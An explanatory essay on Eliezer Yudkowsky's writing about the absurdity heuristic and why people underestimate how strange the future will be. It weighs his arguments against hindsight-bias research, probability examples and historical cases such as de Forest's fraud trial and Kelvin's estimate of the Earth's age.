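# Yudkowsky's essays on the absurdity heuristic and the case against trusting a sense of absurdity

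## What is the absurdity heuristic, and when does Yudkowsky call it a bias?

The absurdity heuristic is the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it looks unlike what normally happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, described it in a September 2007 blog post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. He accepted that the habit usually serves people well, but he objected to its use in forecasting. People often answer a claim about future technology with "that's absurd", which he thought was a very poor reason to reject it.

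The words "heuristic" and "bias" come from cognitive psychology, and Yudkowsky (2008) uses them in that field's sense in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. A heuristic is a quick rule of judgement that usually gives a good enough answer, and a bias is the systematic error that the rule produces where it does not fit. Absurdity bias is therefore the error of relying on the absurdity heuristic when better information exists, or when the heuristic does not work at all.

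Yudkowsky wrote up the experimental psychology in that book chapter before he blogged about absurdity, although the chapter was published later. In June 2006, when he was a research fellow at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), he sent a draft to several mailing lists under the subject line *Two draft papers* and asked readers to report any gross mistakes. A later draft is dated 31 August 2006, and the book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, came out in July 2008. The blog posts appeared in between on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. According to its *About* page, the blog's theme was how to bring beliefs closer to reality despite natural biases, and Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky published *Stranger Than History* on 1 September 2007, the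 post on the absurdity heuristic on 5 September and *Why is the Future So Absurd?* on 7 September.

Hanson's short post *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* partly prompted Yudkowsky's discussion. Hanson quoted the political commentator Ross Douthat, who found it "easy to imagine" that middle-class economic anxiety would dominate American domestic politics for twenty years, and Will Wilkinson's reply that it is just as easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the Great War. Hanson then asked whether people over- or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine. When a reader answered that this was obviously a bias, Hanson replied that a heuristic is not necessarily a bias, and that he was asking whether there was a bias here. Yudkowsky borrowed the distinction but wrote about scenarios that are hard to imagine.

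### The mirror image of representativeness

Yudkowsky explains the absurdity heuristic by way of a better-known one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the name "representativeness" to the practice of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. One of their experiments, which Yudkowsky retells in his chapter, shows how the practice goes wrong. Take a die with four green faces and two red ones, and roll it twenty times. You pick one of three sequences and win $25 if it turns up on successive rolls:

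1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR
3. GRRRRR

Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% picked GRGRRR. It has the largest share of green, so it looks most like the die. But GRGRRR is RGRRR with a green roll in front, so whenever GRGRRR comes up, RGRRR does too. Starting from any given roll, the chance of RGRRR is (1/3)⁴ × 2/3, or about 0.8%, and the chance of GRGRRR is two thirds of that.

On Yudkowsky's account, the heuristic produces the feeling that one sequence "seems more likely", so people in the experiment estimated probability by resemblance without deciding to or noticing that they had.

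If resemblance makes an outcome feel probable, a lack of resemblance should make it feel improbable. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* states the general rule that the less X resembles Y, or the more X violates what is typical of Y, the less probable it seems that X is the product, explanation or outcome of Y. Yudkowsky's examples are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, machines thinking and dead people coming back to life. Thermodynamics makes it almost impossible for an egg to unscramble itself, but no known law prevents a machine from thinking. The two feel about equally absurd, and this is the source of the problem he goes on to describe.

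Yudkowsky presents all this as a conjecture. His definition begins with "If there is an absurdity heuristic", and he leaves open whether it is just representativeness in reverse or a separate mental mechanism. The post cites no experiment that isolates it, so the experimental support is for a related heuristic. The 2008 chapter has sections on ten topics, but none on absurdity.

LessWrong's later community wiki entry, *Absurdity Heuristic*, defines the term a little more strongly than Yudkowsky does. In his definition, the heuristic only lowers the probability people assign to highly untypical situations, while in the entry it classifies them as absurd "or impossible". The difference is large in practice, because evidence can still persuade people who think something is improbable, but they have no reason to look at any if they think it is impossible. The entry also describes the heuristic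 as very useful in normal conditions, because it lets people detect nonsense.

Yudkowsky also guesses that people react more sharply to an absurdity when it would wreck a plan or suggests cheating. A little blue man is equally strange whether someone reports having seen him walking down the street yesterday, plans to jump off a cliff because the man will catch them on the way down, or asks for your wallet and promises that the man will bring you a pot of gold. But in the last two cases, a plan or a bargain depends on him. Yudkowsky had in mind future technology, where the objection "that's absurd" seemed to him unusually violent. The guess would fit the episode he cites a few lines later, in which the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced a fraud charge for telling investors that the human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. It is still only a guess, and the sharper reaction isn't obviously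 a mistake, since believing a false promise does more harm than believing an idle report.

### Where the heuristic becomes a bias

Almost all objects fall when you let go of them, so expecting the next one to fall is nearly always right, but a helium balloon rises. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky considers when such exceptions are predictable and gives three circumstances in which trusting the sense of absurdity is an error.

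Yudkowsky calls the absurdity heuristic a bias in cases where you know the underlying law. "Things fall down" is a surface rule that people learn from everyday experience without knowing what explains it. Gravity pulls on everything, including the air, and an object sinks or rises depending on whether it weighs more or less than the air it displaces. A litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams and a litre of helium less than 0.2, so a ten-litre balloon has roughly ten grams of lift and rises if its skin weighs less than that. Someone who can do this calculation no longer needs the surface rule, which roughly summarizes what the law implies for stones and cups and adds no information about balloons. This is why Yudkowsky says that the calculation should "strictly override" the absurdity of an object falling upward. He also notes that people find it hard to let a mere calculation win before they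 have seen the balloon rise.

The argument holds as long as the calculation is the right one, and Yudkowsky's own chapter describes a case where it wasn't. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test, physicists calculated a yield of four to eight megatons. The bomb produced fifteen, because they had not considered a reaction in lithium-7. Yudkowsky writes that they had "correctly solved the wrong equation". The risk of such an error is negligible for a balloon, but it may not be for a new kind of device.

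His next circumstance extends the point from laws to abstract information of any kind. A person with no theory to calculate from may still have statistics or a body of studies that contradict the surface rule. In Yudkowsky's example, people may reject research that finds no net effect from additional spending on medicine because it contradicts the rule that medicine cures. People misread or ignore abstract evidence for many reasons, and he reserves the term "absurdity bias" for cases in which the sense of absurdity caused the error.

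This argument is looser than the one about the balloon, though Yudkowsky calls it a generalization of it. A law explains the surface rule and so replaces it, but a study only competes with the rule and can be wrong. Suppose a surface rule, backed by long experience, makes you give a claim odds of 1 to 1,000, and you then meet evidence that is twenty times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Your odds should rise to 1 to 50, and you will still disbelieve the claim, without any bias. Yudkowsky allows for this by referring to information that "ought to override" the surface impression, but it is hard to know when it ought to. Some distrust of abstract reasoning is probably sensible. One of the first commenters on the post observed that people may distrust it because it seems more open to error and overconfidence than a direct impression of absurdity, and that those who are bad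 at abstract reasoning will discount it further.

The remaining circumstance, and the one that matters for forecasting, is when people use the heuristic even though it does not work because the thing in question will not keep its surface properties over the period being forecast. People's sense of what is normal comes from the world during their own lives. It is a good guide to next week, but over a long enough period the regularities it was learned from change, even though the underlying laws do not. How strange a forecast seems then mostly reflects how far it is from the present. Yudkowsky writes that the future is "usually" absurd because its surface rules are unstable over fifty-year intervals. People can make this mistake without ignoring any calculation or study. There may be no better information available, but they are still wrong to treat the feeling as information.

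The post does not derive the figure of fifty years. A commenter objected that it skips the interesting and far from obvious question of which aspects of reality keep their surface rules, and for how long. That seems right. Dropped cups still fall and people still grow old, as they did in 1850, but the rules about how far a voice can carry have changed completely. The argument requires only that many of the rules relevant to a given forecast can change, but a single number for "the future" cannot show which ones.

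The blogger Scott Alexander, who quotes the three circumstances in full in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, thinks they are correct but of limited use. He says they cover the rare situations in which somebody gives you clear facts that contradict your intuition, and don't tell a person thinking alone when to dismiss an idea as absurd and when to keep investigating. This criticism applies to the balloon and the medical studies, but less well to the point about the far future, since anyone can see that a forecast is for fifty years ahead without being given a fact about its content.

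### What the laws still rule out

Yudkowsky still thinks some things cannot happen. Many events of the 20th century would have seemed absurd to people in the 19th. They broke surface rules, but as far as anyone knows, none broke the deeper rule that energy is conserved, which physicists already knew in 1850. A forecast of a machine that runs forever without fuel should therefore be rejected, even if it doesn't feel absurd.

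A commenter raised the "nitpick" that nuclear reactions do violate the law of conservation of energy as people understood it in the 1850s, and that physicists saved the law only by redefining mass as a kind of energy. The objection has some merit. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, the fragments have slightly less mass than the original nucleus, and, as Einstein Online's *From E=mc² to the atomic bomb* explains, the difference corresponds to the energy released. A physicist in 1850, who treated mass and energy as separate quantities, would have found more energy and less mass than expected. The Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Energy and the First Law* likewise says that scientists had to modify both laws "a bit".

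But the modification combined the two conservation laws into one, and the total of mass and energy is still conserved. This holds for nuclear reactions too, and the same calculation applies to chemical reactions, where the change in mass is too small to notice. Science-Education-Research's *energy is not conserved in nuclear processes* lists the belief in its title among common misconceptions. Nobody has ever got energy out of nothing. Yudkowsky's sentence is slightly wrong about what people knew in 1850, but it is right about what the 20th century did and did not overturn.

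The objection is stronger if one imagines applying the law at the time. Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 gives about as much heat as burning nearly three thousand tonnes of coal. A careful reasoner of 1850 who counted every store of energy then known would have concluded that this was impossible, by calculation rather than from any sense of absurdity. Lord Kelvin made a similar error. Yudkowsky recalls his proof, from several independent calculations on well-established theories, that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old. Kelvin knew nothing of the nuclear reactions that keep the Sun hot. People have also trusted the law too little, to judge by the Science News headline *Atomic Physics Must Discard Conservation of Energy Law* (1936), but the law has held. A deep law is a far better guide than a surface rule to what cannot happen, but a person applying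 it can still go wrong by missing a term.

Yudkowsky objects only to rejecting a forecast about the far future solely because it sounds absurd. He holds that this practice has had an extremely poor record over the last few centuries, worse even than saying "I don't know". He still thinks critics can contradict a forecast, since they can show that it breaks a scientific law or that its calculations don't work. In the comments under *Stranger Than History*, he remarks that people usually judge absurdity by surface features, without studying the topic in depth. He recommends going "very deep and very technical" before deciding whether a future event is possible.

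## Why, on his account, do people underestimate how strange the future will be?

Many surface rules of 1850 failed within a century, but Yudkowsky thought that few people learn from this to expect some of today's rules to fail too. In *Why is the Future So Absurd?*, published two days after his post on absurdity bias, he gives several reasons, some of them well-studied biases and others guesses from his own experience.

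### How people read the past

When people look back over the last few centuries, they see the world move from conditions that strike them as absurd, such as nearly everyone being a peasant farmer or women having no vote, towards conditions that strike them as normal. Yudkowsky suspects they learn from this that the future grows less absurd over time. But people in any period will see history converge on their own time if they treat it as the standard of normality. To correct for this, he suggests imagining the changes in reverse, so that your electrical appliances vanish or you become a peasant farmer. He says even a pleasant future will feel at least that absurd, which assumes that the coming changes will be as large as the past ones.

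He also blames what social psychologists call correspondence bias, the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character when their circumstances explain it better. His example is the 16th-century entertainment of setting a cat on fire. To the extent that readers think "what horrible people", they fail to notice what horrible times those people lived in, and so miss how different another period can be. A commenter objected that the burnings were part of religious festivals, and that calling them entertainment makes them sound like a trip to the cinema. This objection somewhat supports Yudkowsky's point, because it explains the burnings by an unfamiliar setting rather than by the cruelty of individuals. His only evidence for this mechanism is his own experience.

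Hindsight bias has far more research behind it. It leads people who know how something turned out to overestimate how predictable it was. Yudkowsky adds that they also overestimate how much attention they would have paid to the factors that proved decisive. A history book explains a change by a few factors, but people at the time had many others to think about. He quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

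### The hindsight experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff quotes the same complaint in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), which reports the best-known experiment in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. A hundred students in Jerusalem read a short passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group of twenty read only the passage. Four other groups of twenty also read a sentence that gave the outcome, and each of these groups was given a different one. All five groups then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been.

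| Outcome | Estimate by the group told nothing | Estimate by the group told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, so Fischhoff had misinformed three of the groups, yet their estimates for the outcome they had been told still rose. He made 24 such comparisons across all his passages, and students rated the reported outcome more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He also asked how relevant each fact in the passage was. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. This difference is good evidence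 for Yudkowsky's point about factors 1, 2 and 3.

Yudkowsky writes that the students said what they would have predicted, but in this experiment Fischhoff asked them only how probable the outcomes had been. Fischhoff concedes that knowing who won is a legitimate clue to that probability. In a second experiment, he told eighty students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

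The chapter's other hindsight experiment comes from Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates half-hour recordings about a city with a new drawbridge. An operator to watch it in winter would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. In the group that heard a planning meeting, 19 of 25 students (76%) thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. A second group heard the same testimony in a trial after a flood had happened, and 15 of 26 (58%, though the chapter gives 57%) found the city negligent. In a third group's trial, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the jurors to think of other ways events might have gone, but 14 of 25 (56%) still found the city negligent.

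Yudkowsky concludes that judges cannot simply instruct juries to avoid hindsight bias. But with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of twenty percentage points. Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility, which Yudkowsky leaves out, that the jurors were sensible and the planners were wrong, because people underestimate the chance of anything that has not happened yet. This "foresight bias" would support his thesis about the future more directly than hindsight bias does, but the experiment could not separate the two because nobody knew the true chance of the imaginary flood.

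### How the hindsight results have held up

Half a century of testing supports the existence of hindsight bias, though the effect is smaller and less regular than Yudkowsky's language suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The figures roughly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are of equal size.

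Direct replications of Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, supported the original result. Their study had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication from 2024, but the result it quotes matches the Brazilian one almost word for word, so the two may not be independent.

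Other recent work suggests that hindsight bias depends on what the experimenter measures. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), people misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to what had happened, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable afterwards than before. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), 399 participants also recalled their earlier confidence as closer to their actual performance, by 0.36 standard deviations. Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026), whose study Rubin describes in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, asked 351 scientists at conferences how much they had expected their own results. Those who had written down their plans in advance gave much the same answers as those who had not. If hindsight distorts such judgements and a written plan protects against it,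 the answers should have differed. Blank and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

Instructions may also have some use. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), agrees with the chapter that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but adds that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), people who already knew the outcome lowered their average estimate from about 59% to 49% when the experimenters asked them to judge from foresight.

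None of these studies measures how people judge a century of social and technological change. They make it likely that hindsight leads people to underestimate how much some historical events would have surprised them, but they do not support Yudkowsky's claim that people do so "severely".

### Small floods and single changes

Most adults have lived through large changes, but this does not correct the impression they get from history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that people expect about as much change as they have already seen, while technological change builds on itself and speeds up. Yudkowsky agrees, at least over the last few millennia, but does not accept Kurzweil's reliance on smooth exponential curves in computing power. He thinks people probably perceive computing power logarithmically, so that a 20% improvement feels the same whatever the starting point. Exponential growth would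 then feel like a series of equal steps, and people who extrapolated in a straight line would be about right.

He also doubts that people extrapolate even that far. The chapter's evidence comes from flood plains, where people refuse insurance even at heavily subsidized prices. Robert Kates, who studied these people in 1962, called them "very much prisoners of their experience" and found that they seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. A later study by Burton, Kates and White reported that dams and levees reduce the number of floods but make people careless, so each remaining flood does enough extra damage to raise the average yearly damage. Yudkowsky extends the point to human extinction, a risk people may underestimate because it has never happened.

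In the essay he applies the same idea to forecasting. He suspects that people who try to picture a strange future imagine a single change, no bigger than the biggest they can remember, and leave the rest of the world as it is. Their imagined future has one or two odd features, enough for a good story, but the real future consists of many changes together. This would explain why forecasts are worse for more distant dates. The hypothesis is attractive, but he cites no experiment on how people picture the future, and the evidence about flood plains is only loosely related.

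The chapter also cites evidence that people are too sure of what they rule out. In a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people chose the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right. Up to odds of 3 to 1 they were reasonably well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched how often they were right, but at higher odds they were overconfident. Answers given at 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, and answers given at a million to one or more were right 90% of the time, which would have justified odds of only 9 to 1. In another study, Alpert and Raiffa asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values for unknown quantities, and the true value fell outside that range 38% of the time. A 1982 review of 34 calibration experiments found overconfidence to be the overwhelming pattern.

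Yudkowsky infers that when an expert says "million to one" without statistics or a well-confirmed model, the odds are probably more like 20 to 1, though he warns that the conversion is not exact. It should be applied to absurd forecasts with care. Blind guessing between two answers is right half the time, but rejecting every strange claim somebody could invent about the year 2100 would be right far more often, because most of those claims are false. The experiments are good evidence against saying "impossible" on a hunch, but they do not show that one in ten such claims comes true.

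### A strange future and a strange forecast

According to the chapter, the probability that A and B both happen can never exceed the probability that A happens, so each detail a forecaster adds makes the forecast less likely to come true. This seems to conflict with the obvious remedy for imagining too few changes, which is to imagine more.

People often judge a more detailed claim to be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a concern for social justice, to 88 undergraduates, and 89% of them ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Professional forecasters made a similar error. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and a second group gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the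 same suspension.

The conflict disappears if we separate the claim that some strange things will happen from the claim that these particular ones will. Suppose twenty possible changes all seem absurd today, and each has an independent 5% chance of happening.

- The chance that none happens is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%.
- The chance that three named changes all happen is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.
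- The chance that some three or more of the twenty happen is about 7.5%, roughly 600 times the chance for the named three.

The future is therefore likely to be strange, even though any particular strange forecast is unlikely to come true. Someone who rejects each of the twenty changes will be right about nineteen of them on average, but will still probably be wrong about the future as a whole. One of the essay's commenters wanted forecasters to list a hundred absurd possibilities, bet against each, and still predict that at least five would occur. If each possibility had a 5% chance of occurring, that prediction would have a 56% chance of being right.

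People seem to misjudge combined probabilities in both directions. According to the chapter, they overestimate the chance that seven events, each with a probability of 90%, will all occur (it is 48%) and underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each with a probability of 10%, will occur (it is 52%). Yudkowsky counts extinction among the events people underestimate, because any one of many causes would be enough. People overestimate how likely detailed reassurances are to hold, because every part must be true. If safety requires five independent safeguards to work, and each is 90% reliable, the chance that all five will work is only 59%.

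The example depends heavily on the probability assigned to each change. At half a per cent each, the chance that at least one of the twenty happens falls below 10%. The example depends just as much on the changes being independent. If all twenty depended on a single breakthrough, so that either all or none happened, the chance of at least one would be only 5%, and so would the chance of the named three. Yudkowsky says that technological change feeds on itself, so real changes are probably linked to some degree. That would make a world without any of the twenty more likely than the simple calculation suggests, and a detailed forecast of several related changes less improbable.

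### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore (2006) disputed that people's answers about Linda were mistaken. In *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, he criticized an earlier draft of the chapter's section on conjunctions. SL4 was one of the mailing lists to which Yudkowsky had sent his drafts. Loosemore argued that people in ordinary conversation fill in what a question leaves out. Someone who reads "Linda is a bank teller" beside "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" will probably take the first to mean that she is not active in it. On that reading, ranking the second statement as more probable does not violate the rules of probability.

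Yudkowsky mentions this reading in a draft dated 31 August 2006, five days after Loosemore reposted his criticism. He answers it with the dice bet, in which most students made the same kind of mistake. This is a good answer because a bet on dice gives students much less room to infer an unstated meaning.

In the earlier draft, Loosemore also questioned a study in which one group of students estimated the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than a thousand people, and a separate group gave a higher figure for such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake. He suggested that the first group never thought of earthquakes, an alternative explanation that he said would need testing. The dice bet doesn't address it. Even if he was right, the students' estimates were inconsistent, because the chance of a flood from any cause includes the chance of one caused by an earthquake. But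 if so, the mistake was that the first group's estimate was too low, because they had overlooked a way for a flood to happen. Yudkowsky says something similar about how people judge the future.

Loosemore's last point is that a futurist who lists several trends may be offering separate arguments for one conclusion, without claiming that every trend will continue. It would then be wrong to multiply the trends' probabilities together, because the conjunction rule counts against a forecast only if all its parts have to come true. The dice bet isn't relevant to such a forecast either.

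### Extinction as a story

Near the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky describes a reaction he had seen only when people discussed the largest risks. The Spanish flu killed 25 to 50 million people and the Second World War killed 60 million, and people discuss both as real disasters. When the subject is 500 million deaths, or the end of the species, they seem to move it into what he calls a "separate magisterium", a domain with its own rules. People who would never hurt a child remark that humanity may not deserve to survive. People also seem to think that detailed predictions no longer require any expertise, and they treat whether the story ends well as a matter of taste.

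Yudkowsky thinks people respond more to the description of an event than to the event itself. Human extinction would include the deaths of their own families, but people associate the phrase "end of the world" with prophecy, novels and films. This resembles the absurdity heuristic, since people judge a claim by the kind of thing it sounds like, though here they may calmly accept the claim as easily as disbelieve it. Yudkowsky calls this explanation "only an anecdotal observation of mine" and notes that no one had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss).

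### Accusing other people of bias

A reader who has learned about all these errors can find one in almost any opponent's reasoning. Yudkowsky warns against this more than once, and he discusses confirmation bias before the calibration experiments so that the warning comes first. He cites work by Taber and Lodge on students' views of gun control and affirmative action. The politically knowledgeable students were more prone to biased reasoning because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. Someone who learns about overconfidence but looks for it only in other people will likewise become slower to change their own mind.

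His remedy is to show first that the opponent has made a factual error that matters. Without such an error, he thinks, the psychology is irrelevant. For example, calling a novel about an asteroid strike immature is literary criticism and doesn't help estimate the yearly chance of a real strike, which requires astronomy and the historical record.

The same standard applies to "absurdity bias" and to the essay itself. A person who rejects a forecast as absurd may be relying on a poor rule and still be right, and naming the bias does not make the forecast more probable. Yudkowsky's explanations of why people underestimate the strangeness of the future matter only if people do underestimate it, and the evidence for that has to come from comparing what people expected in the past with what happened.

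## Do his historical examples show that absurdity misleads?

Yudkowsky's historical evidence consists mostly of single cases. A case supports him directly if someone dismissed a claim because it sounded absurd and the claim then proved true. Only some of his examples fit. In others, the mistaken party was relying on a careful calculation, or may not have been mistaken.

### Six strange statements

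In *Making History Available*, the post before *Stranger Than History*, Yudkowsky complains that people read history as they read novels and are less moved by it than they should be. He wants readers to imagine having lived through every past upheaval, and to remember that they "did not guess" what was coming. Robin Hanson wondered in a comment whether a story about an alternative reality could show how surprising the truth had turned out to be. Yudkowsky responded with two short lists and asked which someone in 1901 would have found easier to believe.

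| Invented | True, as a person in 1901 might have heard it |
|---|---|
| If you paint yourself an exact shade between blue and green, you will fall upward. | Two objects can never seem to move relative to each other faster than about 671 million miles an hour, and close to that speed lengths and times change. |
| Billions of black spheres, each larger than all the zeppelins ever built, will float in the sky. Offer one money and it will lower a male prostitute on a bungee cord. | A network will join billions of adding machines, each more powerful than all those built before 1901 put together. One of its main uses will be sending moving pictures of sex disguised as numbers. |
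| Your grandchildren will think it evil to jail thieves instead of spanking them. | Your grandchildren will think it evil to say that a woman should not be president because she is black. |

The speed limit comes from Einstein's special relativity of 1905. If a train moves at speed u and a passenger fires a bullet forward at speed v relative to the train, someone beside the track measures the bullet's speed as (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light, rather than u + v. At ordinary speeds the difference is too small to notice. If u and v are both 90% of c, the bullet passes at 99.4% of c instead of 180%.

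Commenters objected that this would not have astonished a good physicist in 1901. George FitzGerald had proposed in 1889 that moving objects contract, Hendrik Lorentz had proposed it independently in 1892, and equations in which time slows down had appeared by 1899. Physicists also knew the speed of light to within 0.1%. Yudkowsky replied that such papers look more prominent in histories than they were at the time. He agreed that specialists often foresee the most absurd-sounding events, but held that everyone else judges by surface features. Another reader pointed out that many physicists were working on the problem, yet nobody published Einstein's solution until 1905.

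The reply is reasonable, but if the light-speed limit sounded mad to a shopkeeper and only bold to Lorentz, the example shows just that an untrained sense of absurdity is a poor guide to physics. It leaves open whether an informed one is too.

Another objection was that the invented claim about paint is much less plausible than the true one about speed. Physics often behaves strangely at extremes far outside everyday experience, but nothing known in nature resembles gravity reversing at one shade of turquoise and not at neighbouring shades. By 1901 people already had an example of strange behaviour at an extreme. Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays in 1895, and they pass through flesh even though they are the same kind of radiation as light, at a much higher frequency. So someone with a good sense of how physical laws tend to look could have ranked the two statements correctly without knowing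 relativity.

The statement about adding machines sounds absurd partly because of how Yudkowsky wrote it. A computer does add, but "adding machine" leaves out nearly everything that makes the internet understandable. A commenter noted that the black spheres would also become believable if they turned out to be swarms of tiny general-purpose robots. Mark Twain had published a story in 1898 about a device that showed people distant events live over the world's telephone lines, which suggests that the internet was less unthinkable in 1901 than the list implies. But the effect of Yudkowsky's phrasing also suggests that the feeling of absurdity depends heavily on wording, which is a reason not to trust it.

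The statement about the presidency is the best of the three. In 1958 only 38% of Americans told Gallup that they would vote for a well-qualified black candidate from their own party, and by 2007 well over 90% said so. No theory available in 1901 would have let anyone calculate that change. Several commenters, though, easily imagined that spanking might replace prison, since Singapore canes offenders and many people already think prison is cruel. People may find it easier to accept that their descendants will disagree with them about morality than about other subjects, at least in the abstract.

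Nobody put any of these statements to people in 1901, so the lists are a thought experiment. They still show that a true description of the future can sound as silly as nonsense. But Yudkowsky chose the true statements knowing they were true, so the lists don't show how often silly-sounding descriptions come true.

### Lee de Forest's trial

Unlike the lists, the fraud case against Lee de Forest includes a real person who called a claim absurd at the time. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* quotes the accusation that de Forest had made "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" about sending the human voice across the Atlantic "before many years", and that these had led the public to buy stock in his company. Futility Closet, a website of historical curiosities, attributes the words to the district attorney and reports that two years later de Forest sent his voice from Arlington,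 Virginia, to the Eiffel Tower.

Engineers at the telephone company AT&T, rather than de Forest, made the transmission in October 1915, using vacuum tubes developed from his Audion. The prosecutor was soon proved wrong about radio, and he had less excuse than a person in 1901 hearing about the internet. Guglielmo Marconi had reported receiving a telegraph signal across the Atlantic in 1901, and de Forest had broadcast opera singers in New York in 1910. To send a voice across the Atlantic, engineers had to combine two things that radio could already do.

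Yudkowsky tells the story as if the fraud charge had depended on the project seeming impossible. But promoters can cheat investors while selling shares in a technology that will one day work, and the jury seems to have thought that some of these promoters had. It acquitted de Forest but convicted men who had run the company with him. An investor who stayed away because the promises sounded absurd would have avoided losing money, though for a bad reason.

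In 1957 De Forest himself declared that no man would ever travel to the Moon and return, regardless of all future scientific advances. He made this mistake even though he knew more about electronics than nearly anyone alive and had once heard a prosecutor ridicule a correct forecast of his own, so it is arguably better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the trial is.

### Fermi's "Nuts!"

The physicist Leo Szilard realized that a bomb might be possible if a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. According to Yudkowsky, Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" because he considered the possibility too remote to be worth investigating.

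Szilard's own recollection of the episode, which historians of the bomb repeat, gives the anecdote less support. Early in 1939 he asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to speak to Fermi, and Rabi came back with the one-word reply. The two then asked Fermi what he had meant, and he said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

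Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was too high for someone who thought the idea absurd. He was uncertain about a measurable quantity, the number of neutrons released per fission, and within weeks he and Szilard were both running experiments on it. By December 1942 Fermi's team had built the first reactor. Events with a probability of ten per cent should happen one time in ten, so this outcome doesn't show that he had estimated badly. Szilard and Rabi's disagreement with him was about what to do. A ten per cent chance of an atomic bomb in the year Germany invaded Poland justified a great deal of precaution, but Fermi's reply of "Nuts!" suggested that he saw no need for any.

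Ernest Rutherford would have been a better example for Yudkowsky. In September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone hoping to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of the chain reaction soon afterwards.

### Two calculations that failed

Yudkowsky uses Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age and the Castle Bravo bomb in a different argument, to warn committees that careful physicists can be wrong. Nobody in either case dismissed anything as absurd. But both cases seem to contradict the rule in his blog post that a calculation from underlying laws should strictly override how things look on the surface.

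Kelvin assumed that the Earth had begun as hot rock and had been cooling by conduction ever since. Under those assumptions the temperature rises steeply with depth at first, and more and more gently as heat drains from the interior. If the rock started at temperature T above the surface, and the temperature now rises by G per metre of depth, the age is

t = T² / (πκG²)

where κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took T as 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit and G as one degree per fifty feet, and in 1862 arrived at 98 million years. Because the inputs are squared, modest doubts about them make a large difference, and he allowed anything from 20 to 400 million. By 1897 he had narrowed this to between 20 and 40 million, which is the upper limit Yudkowsky cites. Separate estimates of how long the Sun could have been shining seemed to agree. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

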